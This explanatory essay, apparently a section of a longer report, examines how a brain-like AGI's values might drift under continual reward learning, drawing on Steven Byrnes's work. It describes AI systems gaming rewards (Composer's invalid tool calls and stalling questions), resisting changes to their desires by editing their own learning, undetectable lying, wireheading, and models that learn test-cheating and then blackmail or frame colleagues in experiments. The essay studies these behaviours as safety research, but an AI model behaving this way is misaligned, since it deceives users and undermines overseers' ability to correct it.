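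Whether a wider circle of concern counts as an error depends on what the developers intended. Byrnes is inclined to tune an AGI's detectors to people and let it treat animals well because people want that. Such detectors might keep people inside the circle, but they wouldn't stop the system from learning to ignore people it disliked thinking about.

### Does decency need company?

Approval Reward depends on other people, so it might fail in an AGI that had little contact with them or had nothing to fear from them. Byrnes wavered on this for a long time and presents the argument as a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist.

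The pessimist starts from the theory that people mostly act to gain prestige. A superintelligence with that motive would brainwash people into adoring it, then alter their brains so that they could adore it more. The motive to be honest may fail too. When Byrnes is tempted to lie, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed, but only because getting caught is at least slightly plausible. A far more capable system could devise lies that it could not plausibly be caught telling. The pessimist concludes that Approval Reward can produce cooperation among people of similar power, who can catch and shame one another, but can't make a superintelligence kind to humans.

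The optimist replies that Approval Reward also produces pride in one's own virtues, which doesn't depend on changing anyone's opinion. People can care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character without trying to brainwash that figure into liking them. The pessimist answers that pride may last only for a while without real experiences of approval or exposure, and that people do start to behave strangely or badly when they are isolated or have unchecked power over others. The optimist's counterexample is Lee Kuan Yew, who held great power in Singapore for 30 years and, in Byrnes's view, stayed sane and fairly humble. The optimist adds that even if people do need occasional contact, engineers might find the mechanism responsible and adjust it.

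The optimist then examines Byrnes's own honesty. Byrnes worries about getting caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind, yet he will happily disagree with someone in public and annoy them if he is sure he is right. Pride in being honest and correct can explain both, but fear of disapproval can't. Byrnes concludes that some virtuous motives can survive extreme differences in power, but only in a certain kind of setup, which he looks for mainly in the desire-first route.

 

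Under the update rule from the inspection example, an aversion to lying can fade when lies go unnoticed. Suppose the thought of lying starts with a value of −1, the learning rate is 0.1, and every unnoticed lie brings a reward of zero. After 22 such lies, the value has risen to about −0.1. Occasional exposure would hardly help, because if one lie in 50 brought a reward of −1, the value would settle near −0.02. If people stay honest with so little chance of exposure, something other than this simple rule must be keeping them honest.

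In his essay on over-sculpting and under-sculpting, Byrnes suggested that the learned predictor behind compassion may update only when another person is physically present, so that people don't unlearn compassion while they are alone. He has since concluded that pausing updates does not in itself produce kindness and leads more naturally to phobias and risk aversion.

Byrnes is confident that Approval Reward discourages people from secret wrongdoing, at least in the short term. Someone sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside may stay anxious even though they know it can't get out. Similarly, the thought of breaking a norm can stay unpleasant even when the person knows no one will find out. Power adds another difficulty, because powerful people can choose their company and may choose people who flatter them, since flattery is pleasant. Even frank people may start to flatter them.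 Byrnes considers himself frank, but he has felt an unusually strong pull to please the famous people he admires. An AGI with great power might therefore receive plenty of real approval that gave it no information about how well it was behaving.

A commenter on the over-sculpting essay guessed that at least 1–5% of people would keep choosing harmful options if they were rewarded for it and nobody could catch them. The commenter thought that punishment and dependence on others for necessities restrain people more than kindness does. Byrnes broadly agreed. He uses human kindness to show that kind motives are possible, without claiming that they are common. That justifies looking for a way to build them into an AGI, but we can't estimate from it how often they would last.

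### Values learned from culture and argument

The AI researcher Beren Millidge, in a comment on the same essay, objected that Byrnes overstates the role of innate drives. He thinks people learn much of their morality from culture, and that their world-models absorb it like other facts. People then extend this morality by deliberate reasoning, and with enough exposure the conclusions pass into the value function, so that people feel them viscerally. His main example is utilitarianism, the view that one should do whatever most increases everyone's well-being. He argues that hardly anyone before the 18th century had utilitarian intuitions, and that most people who lived among slaves saw nothing wrong with slavery. In his view, some people now feel strongly about the suffering of distant strangers because they have been exposed to the idea for long enough.

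Byrnes thinks people absorb culture because their innate drives make them want to, especially when it comes from people of high status, whereas language models absorb it by learning to predict text. He also argues that every moral movement draws on something people already find motivating, such as compassion, spite or a sense of justice, and that none promotes an arbitrary goal like trees having an even number of leaves. On this view, reasoning can extend compassion to strangers, but it can't create concern without an existing motivation to build on.

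Byrnes and Millidge had disagreed earlier about empathy. *Against empathy-by-default* quotes Millidge's 2023 argument that empathy arises naturally from learned models of reward, so it did not have to evolve as a special ability for its social benefits. On this view, a brain that has learned to dislike its own pain would react similarly to someone else's. Byrnes replies that brains easily learn to feel differently about similar things, as people do about tofu and feta. He argues that if empathy arose only because another person's pain resembles one's own, it would fade once the brain learned that the other person's pain brought no reward.

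Which AGIs could change their values by reading and thinking depends on who is right. If Millidge is right, a system could read moral philosophy, work out the implications and gradually come to want something new, even without anyone it admires or a change in its reward function. If Byrnes is right, a system without social drives could learn everything people have written about ethics and still not care about it. On either account, ideas could change the values of an AGI with such drives, so its developers would have to monitor what it read and concluded as well as whom it worked with.

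Change of this kind could be an improvement, as the end of slavery was. But Millidge points out that modern morality would probably look bad to an ancient Egyptian, because hardly anyone now worships Ra. The Egyptian might accept modern morality after enough reflection, though people who already hold modern values would naturally expect that. An AGI's approval of its own new values would likewise be weak evidence that they were better, because it would be judging them by those same values.

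An AGI could also change the culture it learned from. Byrnes's pessimist imagines one that wants to maximize pleasure but also to respect social norms. Without intending to, it might gradually shift the norms until they permitted what it wanted. The optimist expects a system with foresight to notice the pattern and object to it. Byrnes no longer considers the problem unsolvable in principle, but he thinks this kind of drift could still happen if the two desires were badly balanced.

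### How far are people a guide?

Byrnes argues that the people around a child have less lasting effect than parents tend to think. He cites twin studies, which he says show that identical twins have remarkably similar personalities, and that twins raised by different families in the same country are about as similar as twins raised together. He thinks this is because people try many ways of behaving throughout life and keep the ones that suit their innate dispositions, so a child's habits fade if they stop bringing reward. He accepts that a twin raised in a very different society would probably have quite different goals, and that therapy or drugs can change adults durably.

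This evidence offers only limited reassurance about an AGI. Twin studies compare different people, so they don't measure how far one person's values move over several decades. People with similar personalities can also have different values. Two equally conscientious twins, for example, might work for opposing political parties. In addition, the families in these studies live in the same country and share much of its culture. Copies of an AGI, like identical twins, have the same reward function, but their surroundings could differ far more than two households in one town do.

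Byrnes also thinks early influences fade, as the inspection assistant's starting values did, because learning continues. If he is right, the effects of careful training before release would fade, like those of a strict upbringing.

People also develop their social drives in human bodies and cultures, and at human speed, so human lives don't show what such drives would do in an AGI that differs from us. Byrnes imagines an AGI that thinks 100 times faster than a person and so would have a century's worth of thoughts in a year. It could acquire power that no person has held, and it might be able to rewrite the code that produced its drives. Parents can't choose whom their teenagers admire, but programmers would have some advantages, such as being able to leave out the desire for revenge or use a video classifier to decide whose approval the AGI sought.

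## Would the system choose its experiences to protect or change its own values?

A brain-like AGI would choose many of its own experiences, though programmers would choose some of them. If it understood how its learning worked, it could predict that a job, a book or a companion would change what it wanted, and then seek out or avoid that experience.

### Staying away from a reward

Byrnes has always avoided cigarettes because he doesn't want to get addicted. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, he calls this kind of choice "deliberate incomplete exploration". In reinforcement learning, exploration means trying new actions and entering new situations. Exploration is incomplete if the system has never entered some situation that its reward function would score highly, and deliberately so if the system avoids that situation because it doesn't want its desires to change.

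Avoidance works because the value function learns from rewards actually received. Someone who only reads about nicotine updates their world-model, but Byrnes doesn't think understanding a drug can get anyone hooked on it. A non-smoker considering a cigarette judges the idea with a value function that nicotine has never trained.

However, the agent has to know in advance what would change its values. People know to avoid cigarettes because they have seen others become addicted. An AGI might learn similarly from what happened to its copies, but that wouldn't warn it about new kinds of experience, and it might have to understand an idea before it could tell how the idea would affect it. It would also have to avoid similar experiences, because the value it learns to assign to one thing spreads to others it treats as alike.

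### Changing the learning directly

An AGI could also alter the process that updates its desires. People have little experience of this, because brain surgery is much harder than editing code. Byrnes suggests that an AGI might hack into itself and adjust its learning rates. With a rate of zero, its value function would stay the same whatever rewards it received. It could also build a successor, perhaps a copy of itself with different code for updating desires. Or it could give itself a way to pause between calculating a change and applying it, so that it could inspect the change and discard it.

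That last method doesn't require the system to predict which experiences are dangerous, because it could have an experience and then reject the resulting change in its desires. Byrnes expects an AGI to want to block only certain kinds of change. For example, a delivery system might let itself come to like a better route but block a change that would make it stop caring whether parcels arrive.

### Why an agent would guard its goals

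The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky set out the main argument in 2016, in Arbital's *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default*. Suppose someone offers Gandhi a pill that will make him want to kill people. He refuses because he expects he would then commit murders, and he thinks murder is bad. Similarly, a machine that always does whatever it expects to produce the most paperclips won't make itself stop wanting paperclips, because fewer paperclips would result.

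In both cases the agent judges the change by its present values. If U measures how good an outcome is by those values, the agent accepts a change only if expected U is higher with the change than without it. The agent may correctly predict that its future self will be delighted with the change, but that counts only to the extent that U already includes being delighted as a good.

Byrnes gives the example of a man leading a disarmament project that will take years. Someone offers him a psychedelic drug or a meditation workshop that would leave him blissfully at peace with the world as it is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that he values disarmament at 100 and bliss at 5, and that his chance of success is 60% if he keeps working and 10% if he accepts. Refusing is worth 0.6 × 100 = 60 and accepting is worth 0.1 × 100 + 5 = 15, so he refuses.

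This argument applies mainly to agents with desires about the distant future. Byrnes thinks any AGI will have some, because a system without them would be too ineffective to count as AGI. He therefore treats an AGI's resistance to changes in its desires as a very strong default. He also doubts that developers could accustom an AGI to such changes by revising its reward function often, since the AGI would still judge each revision by its desires at the time.

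### Small steps

The campaigner's answer depends on the size of the change. If a milder drug reduced his chance of success only from 60% to 58%, he would take it, because accepting would be worth 58 + 5 = 63. The blogger Scott Alexander explores where this can lead in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012). In his story, Gandhi turns down a million dollars to become a murderer, but accepts a million to take a pill that reduces his reluctance to murder by 1%, because he would still be a pacifist and could give the money to charity.

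Gandhi might decide to stop after five pills, with 95% of his reluctance left. But by then he will care slightly less about pacifism, and may be comfortable with 90%. If every version of him tolerates a further drop of five percentage points, he will have no reluctance left after 100 pills.

Reward would also change an AGI's values in small steps, as with the inspection assistant. A system that would refuse a drastic change might therefore accept a series of small ones that added up to it. The original Gandhi can predict that each pill would lead him to take the next, but he has a reason to refuse the first one only if he can't commit to stopping later. Alexander suggests that Gandhi could give his most valuable possessions to a friend, who would destroy them if he took more than five pills. An AGI would similarly need a limit, measured from its original values, that its later versions couldn't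 or wouldn't move.

### When agents accept change

Byrnes thinks an agent won't necessarily resist changes to its desires, because its other desires may lead it to accept a change or even seek one out. Some radical teenagers tell their friends to shoot them if they ever become conservative, but many adults are glad that their desires have changed over the decades and think they have become wiser. A cynic might answer that these adults are rationalizing something they couldn't prevent. Even so, Byrnes argues, people show that intelligent, ambitious and self-aware agents don't always try to keep their desires fixed.

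A commenter on his essay doubted that this would hold for minds far more capable than ours. The commenter argued that ordinary people don't pursue their goals hard enough to think of protecting them, whereas a superintelligence would, and said that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had found it unexpectedly hard to design a motivation system without an incentive to protect its goals. The objection weakens the comparison with people, but it doesn't show that every powerful agent would guard all its desires.

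An agent may also fail to prevent a change it dislikes. The Arbital article distinguishes wanting stable preferences from having the skill to keep them. An agent that doesn't understand its own code may be unable to tell which improvements would preserve its goals. It could then leave its code alone, but that wouldn't be enough for a brain-like AGI, whose desires would keep changing unless it acted to prevent this.

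*Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024) investigated "reflective stability", which means that an AI given the chance to modify itself would preserve a property such as its alignment. It found that among the language models of the time, larger and more capable ones had less stable preferences. Those models didn't learn continually from reward as a brain-like AGI would, so the finding is only weak evidence about such a system.

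### Preferences about preferences

People also have preferences about what they want. Suppose Jim dislikes Brussels sprouts because he is innately averse to bitter food, but he likes the idea of being someone who eats healthily, perhaps because his girlfriend was disgusted by his college diet. If his value function assigns −3 to the taste and +5 to being a healthy eater, the total is +2 and he eats the sprouts. This requires Jim to have concepts of both himself and sprouts, and his value function to assign a value to each.

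Jim might also eat sprouts in the hope of coming to like them. He would then be choosing an experience because it could change him, rather than avoiding one for that reason, as he does with cigarettes. An AGI with a concept of itself could also choose experiences to change its own values, perhaps in ways its developers wouldn't want. For example, an assistant that dislikes making hurtful remarks might begin to dislike being bland, and practice being cruel in order to change.

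In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), Byrnes traces an agent's preferences about its own desires to two main sources. One is means-end reasoning. An agent that wants to cure cancer also wants to keep wanting that, because the desire makes a cure more likely. He expects that, by default, an AGI's preferences about its desires will come only from this source, which gives the AGI a reason to keep those desires.

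Byrnes thinks people's desires about their own desires come mostly from Approval Reward, which leads people to want the desires that would impress their friends and idols. Changing therefore feels good if those friends admire personal growth, though being brainwashed feels bad if they despise people who have been. But Byrnes adds that people's desires influence whom they admire, which can mildly lock those desires in. He also says that someone who hopes to impress a real person next year has a goal about the future, and so has the usual reason to protect it.

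An AGI with Approval Reward might therefore be more willing to let people correct it, but anyone it admired could also change its values more easily. Byrnes expects that reflection could change its behavior greatly, because its ideas about what it should want could override its urges, as sometimes happens in people. The changes could be even larger than in people, since the AGI might be able to edit the urges away.

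Byrnes expects that reflection would mainly make an AGI without Approval Reward better at getting what it already wants. An AGI with competing desires for X and Y could get more X by ceasing to want Y, but Byrnes tentatively thinks it would keep both desires. His example is an agent that values outcomes at log X + log Y, so each additional unit of either is worth less than the last. If the agent has ten hours to divide and each hour produces one unit, an even split scores log 5 + log 5, or about 3.2 in natural logarithms, while spending nine hours on X and one on Y scores about 2.2. This agent would therefore count losing its desire for Y as a loss.

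But an agent may have no reason to protect an aversion to something it finds unpleasant in the moment. The commenter who doubted the comparison with people gave the example of someone whose fastest route to work goes through a foul-smelling passage. This person will happily wear a mask, because they dislike the smell and have no wish to keep noticing it. An AGI with a similar aversion to misleading people might look for a way to stop feeling it, while still protecting its long-term goals.

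### Curiosity and wireheading

A curiosity drive would push the system towards new experiences. Byrnes counts curiosity among the non-behaviorist rewards, but he believes it makes misalignment worse. One likely reason is that a curious AGI would try things it would otherwise avoid, such as glossing over a fault. But a curious system with bad values might discover the rewards for behaving well.

Wireheading means seizing control of the reward signal, for example by hacking into the computer's memory and setting the reward to its maximum. Byrnes expects a brain-like AGI to have a weak desire to do this, all else being equal, but not to pursue it regardless of the consequences. He imagines an AGI that gets a reward whenever someone presses a red button on the wall. The AGI comes to want the button pressed, and may take control of it to make sure it is. It knows there is a wire behind the wall,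 but may not want to break through and short-circuit the wire, because by its present values that would destroy something precious and brainwash it into no longer caring about the button.

If the AGI short-circuited the wire even once, a big enough reward could overcome its aversion and make it want to do so again. Suppose wireheading starts with a value of −10, the learning rate is 0.1 and the hacked signal gives a reward of 1,000. The new value is −10 + 0.1 × (1,000 + 10) = 91.

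Another commenter told Byrnes that this safeguard seemed too delicate. The commenter argued that a simple agent might be satisfied with a video of someone pressing the button, a smarter one would care about the real button, and one slightly smarter still would focus on the wire and its own reward circuit. Byrnes replied that an agent that keeps learning would find that the video brought no reward and would lose interest. On the wire, he replied that people can understand addictive drugs and still not want them. That shows that intelligence needn't lead to wireheading, but many people do become addicted, and an AGI might find its reward signal easier to reach than people find drugs.

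The same commenter asked why a mathematician would probably refuse a drug that made them feel they had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Byrnes answered that no innate drive rewards the proof itself. He guesses that mathematicians want the proof because it would satisfy their curiosity and win them admiration. He thinks they might well take a drug that really led to a discovery that felt important and to admiration from people who mattered to them, even if it left the hypothesis unproved.

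They would refuse a pill that gave them only a false memory, because the plan they are considering now involves neither discovery nor admiration. They would refuse one that produced the pleasure directly for the same reason they refuse cocaine. But Byrnes thinks at least some would accept if someone secretly gave them the proof and let them take the credit. He suggests that others would refuse because their social drives respond to what they are thinking, so admiration won under false pretenses doesn't appeal to them.

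### Which values is it protecting?

Deliberate incomplete exploration is always good by the AGI's own standards, or it wouldn't do it. Byrnes points out that for the programmers, it is good if it keeps desires they like from being corrupted, and bad if it keeps desires they dislike from being corrected. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, calls something similar "exploration hacking", a term Byrnes cites but finds too negative to cover both cases.

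If an AGI learns to guard its desires partway through training, it may lock in whatever it happens to want at that point. Byrnes notes that what it wants by then could depend on the order of its experiences, or even on the random numbers used to start its training. So two AGIs with the same reward function could protect different values.

Suppose two copies of the inspection assistant both turn down some work. One values honest reports and avoids users who reward good news. The other has come to prefer playing down faults and avoids users who reward honesty. Their developers may be able to tell them apart by comparing the users each copy avoids, but not by counting refusals. The comparison works only if the developers know what those users reward. If they haven't noticed that some users reward good news, the honest copy may look uncooperative.

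The developers could also ask each copy to explain its refusals. If a copy admitted that it wanted to keep glossing over faults, that would be informative, but a reassuring answer would be much less so, because a dishonest copy would have good reason to give one.

Developers could test this more directly by giving a copy of the system, in a secure setting, the experience that the original avoids. The original would have had good reason to avoid the experience if it made the copy less honest, but would have been avoiding a correction if the copy became more honest. To judge the result, the developers would need to know what honest behavior looked like in the new situation. The copy might also behave well only because it recognized the test, and some changes might take years of experience to appear.

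## What have AI systems that keep learning shown so far?

Nobody has built a brain-like AGI, so all the evidence about how its values would change is indirect. Some existing reinforcement-learning agents keep training a world-model and a critic, but they have no concept of honesty, other people or themselves. Language-model agents have these concepts but learn differently, and many have fixed weights and change only through the notes they keep.

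### Desires that outlast their reward

DreamerV2 is one of the agents closest to Byrnes's design because it has a learned world-model, an actor and a critic. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi et al., 2022) tested it alongside PlaNet, which plans with a world-model but has no critic. Each agent controlled a simulated arm that it saw only through small images. It received a reward for holding the arm's tip over either of two targets in opposite corners. One target gave a reward of 4 and the other gave 2, so the agents learned to prefer the first.

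The experimenters then cut the first target's reward to 1 and confined the arm to a small zone around that target, where every episode now started. The agents kept learning but saw nothing outside the zone. Neither agent worked out that it should now head for the second target from anywhere outside the zone, although an agent with an accurate world-model could have.

Wan and colleagues traced the failure to the store of past experience that both agents train on. When the store still held old episodes, the world-model kept overestimating the first target's reward, and the agents did badly even after they could train everywhere again. Clearing the store when the reward changed let the world-model learn the new reward, but it forgot the rewards elsewhere.

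Wan and colleagues found another cause in a simpler grid world. After the rewards changed, a learner that used its model to update the values of randomly chosen squares changed its route everywhere, but one that updated only the square it was standing on did not. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and a square is five steps from each target. Before the rewards change, heading for the first target is worth 4 × 0.9⁵, or about 2.4, and heading for the second about 1.2. Afterward, the value of heading for the first target should fall to about 0.6, but for the second learner it stays at 2.4 until the learner updates that square. Wan and colleagues think this is partly why MuZero, the program to which Byrnes compares brain-like AGI, failed an earlier version of the test.

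In this experiment, the reward changed but the agents' values did not change with it. This inertia could protect good values from a bad reward in situations the system seldom meets, but it could also preserve bad values after developers had corrected the reward function.

Better engineering can reduce the inertia. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) reports that both agents adapted to local reward changes once their store discarded old experience only from the area that had changed. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) points out that even success on this test would be limited evidence about an AGI, because the test restarts the agent repeatedly and changes a single local reward.

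An agent can also change its behavior a great deal while what it is rewarded for stays the same. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) describes a simulated walking figure that had a random joint weakened by halving its gear ratio. The figure lost its balance and its reward dropped. After more training it could walk again, though it still tripped occasionally. It had learned a new way to walk but was still rewarded for walking upright, so this was a change of skill.

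### A product that learns from its users

Composer, a coding model from the software company Cursor, learns from its users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the model's weights, tests the new version and releases it. The cycle can take as little as five hours. When Cursor compared versions on live users, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the rate at which the model's edits stayed in the code rose by 2.28%.

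Composer also learned to avoid penalties. Cursor originally threw away any example in which the model made an invalid request to use a tool, such as one that reads files. Composer began to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, which raised its average score. For example, if success scores 1, failure scores −1 and a discarded attempt effectively scores 0, an honest attempt with a 30% chance of success averages 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, which is worse than being discarded. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid requests as failures.

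Later, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Without a correction, its editing rate would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the trend and changed the reward again.

If Cursor's account of its own product is right, reward clearly drove both changes. It's less clear that Composer's values changed, because Cursor measured only what the model did in one kind of work. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use than in a simulation, because dissatisfied users expose it. But users can complain only about failures they notice, and the inspection assistant's users were pleased with its worst reports. Composer also differs from a brain-like AGI in that its developers check each batch of learning before releasing it.

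### Cheating that spreads

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) investigated whether a model that learns to cheat at coding also behaves worse elsewhere. They trained Llama-3.3-70B, a language model with publicly available weights, on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests. The model could still pass by exploiting loopholes, such as ending the program before any test ran, and its prompt hinted at them. For comparison, they also trained models on a version with the loopholes closed. They ran each condition five times, using reinforcement learning to update the model's weights for 24 steps in each run.

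Models that learned to cheat did so almost every time by the end of training. The experimenters then put them in fictional situations unrelated to passing coding tests. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system to monitor it. In another, it could frame a colleague for breaking financial regulations so that the company would expand its own trading program. Misbehavior rose as the models learned to cheat, but not in runs where the model never learned to.

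Whether learning to cheat made the model behave worse elsewhere depended on how the prompt described the cheating. When the prompt said that cheating was acceptable in this case, the model still learned to cheat, but it behaved about as well elsewhere as models that had never learned to. Jose and Stastny were replicating a 2025 result by MacDiarmid and colleagues. They acknowledge that another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit from such prompts.

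They also tried to teach the model this view of cheating before reinforcement learning began, by training it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented exploiting loopholes as compatible with good behavior. The model then expressed that view and defended it when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it misbehaved more than models that had never seen the documents. Its runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined measure where higher is worse, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. The views the model expressed before reinforcement learning were therefore a poor guide to how that training would change it.

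This is stronger evidence of a change in values than Cursor's, because the model's conduct changed in situations where it had never received a reward. The comparison with the closed loopholes also makes rewarded cheating the likely cause. But another language model scored most of the results, and the tests can't distinguish a new desire from a role the model had learned to play. *Countdown-Code* (2026) adds that earlier studies don't establish whether cheating comes purely from reinforcement learning or is already latent after a model's previous training.

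### Agents that rewrite their notes

Many language-model agents learn without changing their weights, by writing down what worked and rereading it later. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied both these agents and models that did update their weights. In one of the weight-updating experiments, models set themselves coding problems and learned by solving them. The researchers tested the models every ten steps over 200 training steps and found that they responded safely to harmful requests less and less often. They saw this sort of decline even when the self-generated training data contained nothing explicitly harmful.

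In another experiment, a coding agent with fixed weights spent three rounds writing notes on strategies drawn from its attempts to fix software bugs. It refused 99.4% of harmful coding requests before it had any notes, but only 54.4% when given the notes. Instructing it to treat the notes only as a reference raised the refusal rate to 66.9%.

Shao and colleagues also followed a customer-service agent through 100 simulated rounds, testing it on ten queries after every ten rounds. Its behavior was stable until round 60, when it suddenly got worse. According to the logs, it had recently granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and then adopted the rule that refunds lead to high ratings. The rating worked much like a reward, though the agent stored what it learned as text. Ten queries are too few to put much weight on the exact timing, but the case shows how one event could cause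 an abrupt change with no sign of it in the previous fifty rounds.

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated personal assistants that kept learning with copies that didn't. The learning assistants did five ordinary tasks and could rewrite their instructions, memory procedures or tools. They received feedback on whether they had completed each task, but not on whether they had acted safely. The experimenters then switched off the rewriting and gave each assistant and its copy five new tasks. One assistant had built a tool that removed private details only if someone asked it to.

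Across all the candidate safety tests the experimenters tried, the assistants that had rewritten themselves failed 1,105 of 3,435, or 32%, and their unchanged copies failed 833, or 24%. Self-editing therefore made failures more common, but most of them would probably have occurred anyway. In the 720 selected tests, the learning assistants failed 316 and the copies failed none, but that gap is inflated because the experimenters had searched for tests that the learning assistant failed and its copy passed. Self-editing also raised the share of tasks completed in the selected tests from 35.7% to 47.2%, which gives developers a reason to want it.

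These agents' values may not have changed. An agent with fixed weights is the original model plus its notes, so the original model would make the same choices if it had those notes. This suggests that only the agent's beliefs have changed. But some notes are standing instructions, such as to fill in every form completely without asking for confirmation. If those instructions count as part of the agent, its goals have changed.

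An agent can depart from its assigned goal even without the notes. Arike and colleagues, in *Technical Report* (2025), call this goal drift and found more of it when tasks were long and other people pushed for a competing goal. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), Menon, Saebo and colleagues repeated the earlier team's stock-trading simulation with newer models. Each agent had to maximize profit while messages urged it to invest in companies with low emissions. The drift score was 0 if the agent put all its money into stocks that served the assigned goal and 1 if it put everything into other stocks.

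Over 30 steps and ten runs, GPT-4o-mini drifted from its assigned goal, while the newer models showed little or no drift. The experimenters then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted. Several copied its mistake for the next ten steps, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. Some of the others seemed to recognize the right goal but did not pursue it. The models received no reward and their weights did not change, so they were responding to the text in their context. They probably failed to follow instructions, rather than undergoing a lasting change in their values.

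### Do language-model results apply to brain-like AGI?

Byrnes doubts that results from language models carry over to brain-like AGI. In *The technical alignment problem*, he argues that language models' abilities come "overwhelmingly from imitation learning". A model trained to predict human writing can produce similar writing without first wanting to, unlike a person who copies a colleague. Byrnes thinks imitation is why chatbots mostly follow instructions in a common-sense way, and that developers of brain-like AGI couldn't rely on it. If he is right, GPT-5.1's steadiness in the trading simulation gives little reason to expect the same of a brain-like AGI, and other models' failures wouldn't carry over directly either.

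Byrnes's premise that language models get most of their ability from imitation may become less accurate as developers change how they train them. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) attributes the models' recent rapid improvement mainly to more reinforcement learning, particularly with rewards for answers that a program can check. Byrnes could still be right, since a model's latest gains can come from reward and the rest of its ability from imitation. But reward can also undo some of what imitation provides. Training on human examples keeps a model's language close to ordinary human language. A reward for the final answer doesn't constrain the reasoning before it in this way, and the paper describes models whose reasoning is occasionally illegible to people. The more reward shapes language models, the more relevant their failures become to the system Byrnes describes.

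Whether a result applies to brain-like AGI depends on what caused it. Composer exploited a gap in its reward, and any capable learner trained on that reward would have had the same incentive. Agents that weren't language models also exploited gaps in their rewards, such as the Tetris-playing program that paused the game. The inherited drift in the trading simulation probably applies least, because Arike and colleagues found that pattern-matching to earlier text contributed to such drift. A brain-like AGI could read a predecessor's records without being inclined to continue them.

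It is less clear whether Jose and Stastny's result applies to brain-like AGI. They think their documents failed because the model already associated cheating with other bad behavior, an association it probably learned from human writing. A brain-like AGI could read the same writing and understand the association without acting on it. But Byrnes's story, in which small omissions lead to a bid for power, also requires that rewarding one kind of misconduct make other kinds more attractive. The experiment shows that this can happen in a trained neural network, but not how far it would go in a system whose value function had learned from a lifetime of rewards.

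Good conduct in language models is even weaker evidence. If it comes from imitating people, a brain-like AGI might have nothing that plays the same role. But some of the bad results may also be specific to language models. For example, a model that gradually stops refusing harmful requests may just be losing a habit that its developers added late in training.

### An experiment that nobody has run

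Nobody seems to have trained an agent with Byrnes's architecture, determined what it wanted at a simulated release, and then tracked its desires through long use. Researchers could start with an agent like DreamerV2 in a simulated town, where it would inspect machines and report faults to other characters. Its reward function would stay fixed and include the other characters' approval. The researchers would train the agent until it reliably reported faults even when nobody responded, then save a snapshot of it.

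Researchers could place some copies among characters who liked accurate reports and others among characters who liked good news. Both groups would keep learning. A third group would hear the same good-news lovers and update its world-model, but its value function would stay fixed. At intervals, the researchers would pause all learning and give every copy choices it had never faced, with no reward for either option. If only the copies that learned from praise for good news began to hide faults, the experiment would show that reward changes values the way Byrnes predicts. If the group with the fixed value function changed just as much, new beliefs would probably be responsible.

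The researchers would need to check for a simpler explanation. A value function scores the world-model's internal representations, so the scores could become meaningless if those representations changed. Retesting the copies on familiar choices would help to detect this. A harder problem is that current agents of this kind may be unable to form a concept of honesty. They could learn which reports earned approval, but if they didn't drift, the researchers would learn little about whether a system that understood what it was hiding would drift.

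## Would switching off reward-driven learning at release hold the values in place?

The inspection assistant's values drifted because each reward moved its value function by a fraction set by the learning rate α. The simplest remedy is to set α to zero at release. The update rule then becomes V(s) ← V(s), and after a million flattering users the assistant would still value reporting a fault at 0.8 and glossing over one at 0.1. Its world-model would keep learning, so it could still find out about new machines and new kinds of fault.

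Switching off reward-driven learning at release would solve several problems. Copies that went to work for debt collectors and for chemists would keep the same value function. A curious system could try glossing over a fault without learning to like it. The reward function would still influence how each thought is evaluated, through the Steering Subsystem, but it would not permanently change the value function.

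In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes takes the idea seriously but concludes that a global freeze is too crude. The idea also depends on beliefs and desires sitting in two connected but separate learned stores, as Byrnes expects, so that programmers can freeze one and leave the other running. John Wentworth expects a single larger structure that holds both implicitly. If Wentworth is right, there may be no separate learning rate to set to zero.

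### What the system would lose

A freeze might make the system less capable. Byrnes thinks the loss depends on how much of its competence comes from planning rather than habit. To plan, the system imagines a course of action and judges where it leads, which takes a good world-model but no new desires. A habit stores the result of earlier planning as a desire for an intermediate step, as when the walk to the candy shelf became attractive in itself.

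Suppose a repair takes five steps, with ten options at each. A planner that values only the finished repair may have to consider 100,000 sequences. If its value function has learned how promising each intermediate stage is, it can compare ten options at a time, or 50 in all. After a freeze, the system would keep these learned estimates for the machines it knew at release but could not form them for later ones. Remembering facts, such as which valve to open first, could make up for some of the loss. Byrnes expects the loss to be tolerable. If some new desires proved necessary, he would allow them but keep them too weak to outweigh the important ones, so the freeze would no longer be global.

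Freezing the world-model too would hold the system's behavior much steadier. In a comment on the essay, Beren Millidge says freezing both the values and the representations beneath them is the only general answer he can think of to radically new situations. Byrnes rules this out because he thinks an AGI that couldn't build on what it learned would get nothing important done. Language models with fixed weights do a lot of useful work, so his claim is too strong for AI in general. But many of them work around their fixed weights by keeping notes, and Shao and colleagues found that this can change their behavior too.

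### Choosing the moment to stop

Engineers already use a similar trick, called early stopping, to limit overfitting. They set aside some of the data, train the model on the rest, and keep the version from just before its errors on the set-aside data start to rise.

Byrnes suspects that "don't be misleading" is neither simpler than "don't get caught being misleading" nor learned first. If he is right, switching off reward-driven learning would not work for desires, because the system would never pass through a stage of wanting to be honest. Stopping earlier would only give a weaker version of the wrong desire. For the same reason, he doubts in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* that a well-timed freeze could lock in good motives.

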